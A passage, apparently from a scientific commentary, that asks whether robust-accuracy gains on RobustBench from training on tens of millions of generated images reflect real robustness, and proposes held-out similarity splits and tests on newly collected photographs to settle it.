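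Pan and colleagues are also right that a high score on RobustBench can be mistaken for more general robustness. Tens of millions of generated images can densely cover ten classes of tiny pictures. A classifier that is robust because of this coverage may be much less robust on images from another source that are unlike any the generator produced.

Two experiments would help settle the question. One could choose the most similar 1% using half of the test images and measure robust accuracy on the other half. If the gain is as large there, near-duplicates of individual test images can't explain it. One could also test the leading models on newly collected photographs and see whether those trained on the largest generated sets lose more accuracy than the others. Changing α would not answer the question, because it leaves the same generated images in the training set.
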